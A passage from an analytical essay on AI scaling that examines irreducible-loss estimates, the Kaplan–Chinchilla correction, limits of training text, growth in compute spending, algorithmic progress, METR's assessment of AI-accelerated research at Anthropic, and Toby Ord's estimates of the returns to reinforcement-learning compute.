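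Which figure is more informative depends on whether a model's usefulness follows its total loss or the part of that loss that can still be removed. This matters for Toby Ord's argument that returns to scale are poor.

### How much depends on the floor

Nobody can measure the irreducible loss directly. A trained model's loss gives only an upper bound, so any lower estimate is an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte for the text it uses. On that text, the open-weight models Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base have losses of 0.638 and 0.682. Subtracting the irreducible loss leaves 0.044 and 0.089, so Kimi has about half the reducible loss of DeepSeek, although its total loss is only 6.5 percent lower. If the irreducible loss were 0.55, Kimi's reducible loss would be about two thirds of DeepSeek's.

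The exponent also depends on the assumed floor, as in the earlier worked example. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits scaling laws to models of text and images. When the floor was set to a twentieth of its estimated value, the exponent for text was only 0.073, so each halving of the loss above the floor would take 13,000 times the compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that leaving out the floor changed the exponent for one family of models by nearly a factor of two.

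Small experiments give poor estimates of a scaling curve's floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs each, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their floors varied greatly. Estimates of the floor become reliable only once the curve begins to level off.

Even a single set of results allows very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of scaling experiments, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, and looked for all the constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending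 on the set. This was partly because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

Besiroglu and colleagues give E, the irreducible loss, a standard error of 0.03, which is about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Another group, whose experiments used much less compute, found an exponent of about 0.1 for reducible loss, which would mean that each halving takes a thousand times the compute. The best estimate from the Chinchilla data is fifty times the compute per halving, but it should not be treated as exact or universal.

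### Why the earlier advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended while the rate was still high. This made training on less text look worse than it was.

That explanation was mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then changed one setting after another, using more than 900 training runs on two datasets.

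| Settings | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch and learning rate for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 to 0.52 |

Kaplan and colleagues had originally measured 0.88 and arrived at 0.73 after adjusting for the size of the batch.

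The last layer of a language model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer's compute out of their count, which made little difference for large models but missed up to about 90 percent of the compute used by the smallest. This made the small models look smaller than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

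In every run, Kaplan and colleagues gradually raised the learning rate over about the first 1.6 billion tokens, a period called warmup. Some of the small models should have used fewer tokens than that for their entire training, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past warmup. Larger models then seemed to need hardly any additional text, so it appeared that nearly all extra compute should go toward making models larger. The fixed batch size of about half a million tokens added to the problem, because it left the small models with only a few hundred parameter updates.

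Pearce and Song gave more weight to how parameters were counted. They calculated that, at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary would by itself raise an exponent of about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. Their own tiny models gave 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters. But they compared their results with the adjusted figure of 0.73 and did not identify the problem with the warmup. Porian and colleagues' account is more complete because they started from the unadjusted figure and used about a thousand times as much compute.

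The effects of all these faults shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of training, and the choice of batch size matters less. Kaplan and colleagues had therefore measured a trend that was partly due to the small size of their models, and extrapolated it to larger models, where it no longer held.

### What following the law cost

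The corrected formula can be used to estimate how much compute developers wasted. The last column of the table below shows what fraction of its actual compute each model would have needed to reach the same loss with the best split. The figures are approximate because the models did not all use the same text and tokens.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Size term (nats) | Data term (nats) | Compute needed with the best split |
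|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 61% |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 34% |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 0.081 | 0.075 | about 100% |

Each of the larger models had a smaller size term than Chinchilla but a much larger data term. Megatron-Turing NLG used almost 50% more compute than Chinchilla but had a higher estimated loss.

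Nobody could have spotted the mistake from GPT-3's success, because returns diminish so strongly that wasting a lot of compute barely changes the loss. By this formula, the best split of the same compute between parameters and training data would have lowered GPT-3's loss by only about 0.016 nats, less than 1 percent. With the best split, GPT-3 could also have reached its actual loss using almost two fifths less compute.

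This weakens the fourth premise of the case for scale, that no method using less compute leads to the same ability. Such a method existed in 2020, and finding it took careful experiments with small models. One of Porian and colleagues' series of runs used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a three-thousandth of the compute used to train Gopher. The correction does not weaken the first premise, however, since the new law also predicts that more compute will lower the loss.

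*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a given training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text, which raises the training cost but makes each answer cheaper.

### The supply of text

Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, a model trained with a billion times as much compute needs only about 270 times as much text. If model size and text grow in equal proportion, the model needs about 32,000 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion.

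The most recent estimate of the supply, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), is around 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after allowing for quality and some repetition. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, developers will be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the amount of text on the web increases roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially.

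At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. By the corrected formula, the reducible loss would have halved nearly three times by that point. At 200 tokens per parameter, a ratio that might suit a model with many users, the text would run out at a tenth of that compute. After that, making the model larger would reduce only the size term, and the data term would keep the loss above the irreducible level.

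The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can't show how well this works because it doesn't distinguish between fresh and repeated tokens, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended the formula and found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. It also found that adding code to the training data could roughly double the room for further scaling.

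Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text as the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss. In the second epoch, or pass through the data, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. At up to 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, five epochs are equivalent to three times the original text, which would lower the data term by about a third.

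Repetition also has a limit. With a fixed collection of text, the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong estimated that, with half a billion distinct tokens, the loss would be lowest at 164 million parameters and about five epochs, and that a larger model or more epochs would raise it. These models are very small by current standards, and the limit depends on how developers train them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data, and with ensembles, which pool the predictions of several models. With 200 million tokens, this approach could eventually match a standard one that used about five times as much text.

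Developers can also have a model write new training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, found that a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone when the data budget was large. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary text. Mixtures containing model-written textbooks showed signs of model collapse, in which training on model-written text makes later models worse.

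Rephrasing extends the supply of human text but still depends on it, since each passage starts from a document that somebody wrote. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which also uses rephrasing, reports that the benefits level off once the rephrasing model reaches a moderate size. It also warns that good synthetic text is hard to produce, especially for larger models and training budgets, and could become extremely expensive.

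## 2018 to 2026: where the extra compute came from

Training on more text takes more compute, and Sutton expected falling prices to provide it. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much each year as the year before. The compute used to train the largest models has grown much faster, mostly because developers have spent more money.

In *AI and Compute* (2018), published a year before Sutton's essay, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. It grew 300,000-fold from the image network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, while Moore's law would have given about a sevenfold increase. They attributed some of this growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing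 to pay for them.

One of their data points now looks doubtful, because Epoch AI's database puts AlphaGo Zero at only about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute. The growth rate is better supported. In the same database, Google's translation network of September 2016 used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, an elevenfold increase each year. That pace did not last. Epoch AI finds that compute grew 4.4 times a year over the whole period since 2010, again mostly because of increased spending.

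### Dividing up the growth

Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and the performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4. Budgets must then grow by the remaining factor, 4/1.4 or about 2.9, to pay for more chips or for longer use of them. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. That leaves a factor of about 2 (2.9/1.4) for spending on larger clusters of chips.

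| Source of growth | Each year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance per dollar | 1.4 times | 5.4 times |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 times | 5.4 times |
| More money spent on the cluster | 2.04 times | 35 times |
| All three multiplied together | 4 times | 1,024 times |

A developer with a fixed budget would have 5.4 times as much compute after five years, not 1,024 times. Cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.

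The measured rates are somewhat higher but divide between spending and chip performance per dollar in nearly the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, and chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two rates gives 5.2, close to the measured 5.

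Chip sales provide a separate check. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 over that period, so the computing power sold per quarter rose by a factor of about 40. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement in performance per dollar again accounts for about a quarter of the growth.

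The price figures are imperfect because they use each chip's peak performance, which real training never reaches, and value Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Still, a small error in the rate of improvement would hardly change the conclusion, because spending grew much faster.

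The extra spending changes when Sutton's argument applies, but not which methods it favors. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At the pace of Moore's law, a developer with a fixed budget would have waited about 27 years for that increase. Developers got it sooner by spending more, as IBM and DeepMind had done in chess and Go.

### What a training run costs

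In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they were released. Chips remain useful after a training run, so the researchers counted only the value the chips lost during each run, plus energy. They assumed chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year.

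This method puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million, twenty times as much, and a developer that owns its chips needs the larger sum before it can start. The cost per run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9). Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend implies about $500 million for early 2026, which matches Bengio and colleagues' later estimate for a leading model.

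The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. For GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments, failed attempts and staff. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, and energy only 2 to 6 percent.

Companies now spend far more on compute in total than any single run costs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending on AI, which pays for chips and data centres, at close to $1 trillion a year.

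### When budgets stop growing

Training costs cannot keep rising 3.5 times a year for long. At that rate, a $1 billion training run today would be followed in five years by one costing $525 billion, more than half of what the industry now invests annually.

Two other sources of growth may run out sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects that they could hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with a factor of 5 for training compute.

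Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. Because chips and algorithms improve, a shorter run that starts later can overtake a very long one. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. Developers could respond by using more chips at once, at a higher cost.

If budgets and training times both stopped growing, training compute would increase only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.49 times a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half at present. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss requires a fiftyfold increase in compute, which would take nearly ten years instead of about two and a half.

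The effect of slower compute growth on what models can do is harder to predict. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. Time horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from 5 times a year to 1.49, a time horizon that had doubled every six months would take about two years to double. But the model assumes that AI systems could not keep improving their own software without more compute, and whether they could is one of the main points in dispute.

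### How researchers measure better algorithms

Developers can also get more from the same compute by finding better methods. Researchers measure this by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach a given level of performance.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 on two standard text datasets. They fitted a scaling law in which a parameter or token can lower the loss more in a later model than in an earlier one. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. The 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year.

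Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. With flat budgets, it would still grow about 4.5-fold a year if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

An efficiency gain that is the same at every scale lowers the loss curve without changing the scaling exponent. The advantage of a larger exponent, however, grows with scale. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one 0.06, and they perform equally well at one unit of compute. To match the new method at a thousand units, the old one needs 4 times as much compute. It needs 16 times as much at a million units and 100 times as much at ten billion.

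### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of the past gains in efficiency may have come from methods whose advantage grows with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the training algorithm or the way the network represents word order. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the older recurrent design, they improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for untested improvements added, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

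Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level they used for 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements a factor of 2.6. Together, these made training about 3,360 times as efficient, a gain of roughly 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20 times.

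The extrapolation is long, since none of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot. Researchers also have far more experience tuning transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The result still fits earlier evidence. Kaplan and colleagues had seen LSTMs fall behind on long passages. Hestness and colleagues had found no difference in slope between two designs, but both were recurrent networks.

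If the result is right, part of what looks like steady invention is growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. As developers train these models with more and more compute, their efficiency grows about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2 times that of an ordinary transformer. A developer who used the LSTM as a baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in a year without any new inventions.

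This supports Sutton's argument, because the transformer is a general method whose lead grows with computation. But if the largest gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and researchers with small budgets might overlook an important method because it looks mediocre in their experiments. The estimate above, that effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year with flat budgets, would then be too high.

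### The argument for repeated efficiency doublings

Lu's theoretical paper *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (March 2026) distinguishes the "logical compute" in a scaling law, meaning the work involved in training a model, from the time and power needed to do that work. The time and power depend on efficiency, which in turn depends on chips, number formats, network design and software. A developer that halves the energy needed for each operation stays on the same scaling curve but needs half as much energy to reach any given point on it.

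Lu then asks what happens if the physical resources used each year stay constant while efficiency doubles r times a year. The fraction of today's reducible loss that remains after t years is

(1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2))^(−b).

Lu sets b at 0.063. Without efficiency gains, compute accumulates at a constant rate, and the reducible loss is only 14 percent lower after ten years. It is 25 percent lower if efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and 31 percent lower if efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate an earlier study found for image-recognition algorithms.

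The word "requires" in the title is too strong for the past few years, when most of the extra compute came from larger budgets. The title is sound as a claim about the long run, because budgets cannot grow much faster than the economy forever. The bigger problem is the necessary rate, since efficiency would have to double about every five months to keep training compute growing fivefold a year on a flat budget. Chip performance per dollar takes 1.7 years to double. Lu's argument shows that such gains are needed but not that they will happen, and Lu admits that AI has no agreed schedule for them.

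### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

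Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

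Training compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but METR was confident that its growth had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been especially useful here. The published figures alone are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling, so accepting METR's narrower conclusion requires trusting its judgment. METR's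 reviewers took no payment from Anthropic, which is some reason to trust them.

The measure is also limited to well-specified tasks, and many of the benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. METR used benchmark results rather than pretraining loss. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for pretraining loss in the following weeks. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the later pace would look more exceptional than it was.

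If AI doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute supplies part of the growth in effective compute. If that part does not speed up, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress with no extra compute takes 9 times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates about 10 times, with much uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12 times.

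Even if training compute does not explain the acceleration, the compute used for experiments might. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Ten times as much labour alone would make progress 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both would make it ten times as fast. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and if Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below half. This argument is based on incentives, not on Anthropic's records.

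### AI-assisted research and the bitter lesson

In METR's finding, better ideas seem to have produced an acceleration that more training compute did not. But much of the work on those ideas came from models that had learned from data with enormous amounts of computation, so the finding fits the bitter lesson better than it first appears to. Sutton wanted researchers to build general methods that can make discoveries, instead of programs that contain what people have already discovered. A language model that helps find a better training algorithm is much closer to that than Deep Blue was, with its thousands of chess features.

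The models also need compute to write and test code. A company with such a system can turn compute into new algorithms, which earlier developers could get only by hiring people. Beren had wondered how human improvements in efficiency fit into Sutton's framework. The more of these improvements come from machines, the easier they are to count as products of search and learning.

People still matter a great deal. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. The models also learned from papers and code that people wrote. The evidence so far is about people and machines working together, so it cannot show that general methods would do as well without human experts.

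The finding is harder to reconcile with the case for scale, which depends on there being no cheaper way to reach the same ability. If better algorithms can double the pace of progress, a developer might gain more by spending its next dollar on research than on a larger training run. How far this can go depends on whether research itself runs short of compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the acceleration refutes the strictest view of this bottleneck, on which extra labour achieves little unless compute grows faster too. Davidson still thinks it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow research later, particularly if many of the best algorithms work only at scales nobody has tried yet.

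A developer could separate these possibilities by giving the same AI researchers different amounts of compute for experiments and comparing how much their best methods improve a model of fixed size. If the gains kept growing with compute, AI-assisted research would be a new example of the bitter lesson. If they soon levelled off, or if the best methods came mainly from teams with more human experts, that would be evidence against the lesson.

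## 2024 to 2026: from larger models to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that leading AI companies were getting less from larger models than they had hoped. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The reports relied largely on unnamed employees and contained no loss curves. In December, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of training data does not, because there is only one internet.

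### A curve that holds but no longer pays

A larger model can disappoint its developer by performing worse than the fitted scaling curve predicts. It can also match the curve but improve too little to justify its cost, either because customers won't pay enough for the improvement or because the developer could gain more by spending the money elsewhere. The reports from 2024 are consistent with either case.

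OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online question-and-answer session, Toby Ord put its compute at ten times that of earlier models. If the starting point is GPT-4, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss, which lowers the total loss only from about 1.90 to 1.87 nats. A model that matched this forecast could still disappoint people who remembered the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took far more than ten times the compute.

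The capabilities of such models are hard to compare because most benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are informative.

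Epoch AI gives these scores for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Released | Reasons at length before answering | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o (latest 2024 version) | November 2024 | No | 129.4 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 137.5 |

GPT-4.5 was the best model that answered without long reasoning, and it scored two points above the trend for such models. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored five points higher two months earlier. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a cheaper model with almost the same score as GPT-4.5, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

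GPT-4.5's improvement was still consistent with the scaling laws, so its withdrawal casts doubt on whether a better model is worth its cost, not on the laws themselves. Ord likewise thinks that adding chips to pretraining is ceasing to produce enough practical benefit, but he is neutral on whether the official scaling laws will continue to hold. The scores of o1 and GPT-4.1 also count against the fourth premise of the case for scale, that there is no cheaper route to the same ability.

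### How o1 used compute differently

OpenAI had shown a cheaper way to improve models in September 2024, when it announced o1. RL training had made the model's long reasoning more likely to lead to a correct answer. Dario Amodei later wrote that developers had mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that RL for this kind of reasoning had become "a new focus of scaling" in 2024. Ord quotes the passage in the essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

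OpenAI did not publish its training method, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. At each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems. An attempt can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of solution. A program checks the final answer and awards 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The algorithm then subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score, and makes attempts with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

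This training gives the model little feedback for the computation it uses. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token it predicts, but here it may generate up to 14,000 tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. This ratio does not directly measure how much a model improves, however, because a bit about whether a solution worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a web page.

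OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in RL training, and the other against inference compute, which is the compute used to answer. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) measured their slopes. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the logarithmic compute axes, but Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, extra inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while extra RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent.

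The points on both charts lie close to a straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. At Ord's slopes, gaining ten percentage points takes 2.2 times the inference compute or 4.6 times the RL compute. The table shows how these factors compound. Its RL column extrapolates well beyond the range of OpenAI's chart.

| AIME accuracy | Inference compute, if RL stays fixed | RL compute, if inference stays fixed |
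|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 22 | 460 |
| 70% | 46 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

The first ten points take 1.2 extra units of inference compute, and the last ten take 54. With RL compute, the first ten take 3.6 extra units and the last ten take about 7,800.

RL and inference also depend on each other. Ord compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that RL helped somewhat even when their answers were equally long. But most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which the base model could not have used productively. Ord estimates that RL added around 1 percent to the training cost of the early reasoning models, whereas generating 30 times as many tokens makes each answer about 30 times as expensive.

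### Ord's million-fold projection

Ord then checked the RL slope against later models. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, showed accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, a nearly identical slope. Since o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, it should also have matched o1's performance with about a third as many tokens, and this was roughly true in OpenAI's charts. The same held between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of programming and science, assuming GPT-5 received ten times as much RL training as o3.

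By this rule, multiplying RL compute by 10 gives the same benefit as multiplying inference compute by about 3. It takes 100 times the RL compute to match 10 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times to match 100 times.

Ord compared RL with pretraining using a figure from Andy Jones and Epoch AI, who had both estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Each new model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. If such a jump is equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute, and RL compute must grow by the square of that factor to have the same effect, a similar jump through RL alone takes a million times the RL compute.

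Scaling up RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because RL started from almost nothing. Suppose RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Increasing RL compute tenfold raises the total by only 9 percent. A second tenfold increase makes RL compute equal to pretraining compute and raises the total by 82 percent. A third multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

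A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute already matched its pretraining compute. Ord calculated that multiplying Grok 4's training compute by a million would mean replacing each of its 200,000 processors with five data centres as large as the one that trained the model, and running them would take five years of the world's electricity production. He concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might have one more cheap tenfold increase left. In February 2026 he wrote in the discussion thread that he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

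The argument about the starting point holds whatever the exact slope is, since no company can keep multiplying its largest expense as easily as it multiplied a tiny one. The million-fold figure is much less certain. It is based on unnumbered charts of one company's results on one competition. The comparisons between successive models attribute the whole improvement to RL, although the developers may also have changed the pretrained model or the data. Small errors in the exchange rates also produce large errors in the final figure. If the RL slope were two thirds of the inference slope instead of half, a jump would take about 32,000 times the RL compute instead of a million times.

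### What happens when RL training continues

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL directly. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), including a single run of 100,000. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters. At intervals, the model attempted 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training, and the share of correct attempts gave its score. The researchers fitted the results with

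R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the score after compute C, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived, and B determines how steeply the score rises. On a logarithmic compute axis, the result is an S-shaped curve.

Suppose B is 1. A run achieves 9 percent of its possible gain with a tenth of C_mid, 50 percent with C_mid, and 91 percent with ten times C_mid. These three points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic axis. At 100 times C_mid, extending that line gives 132 percent, while the S-curve gives 99 percent.

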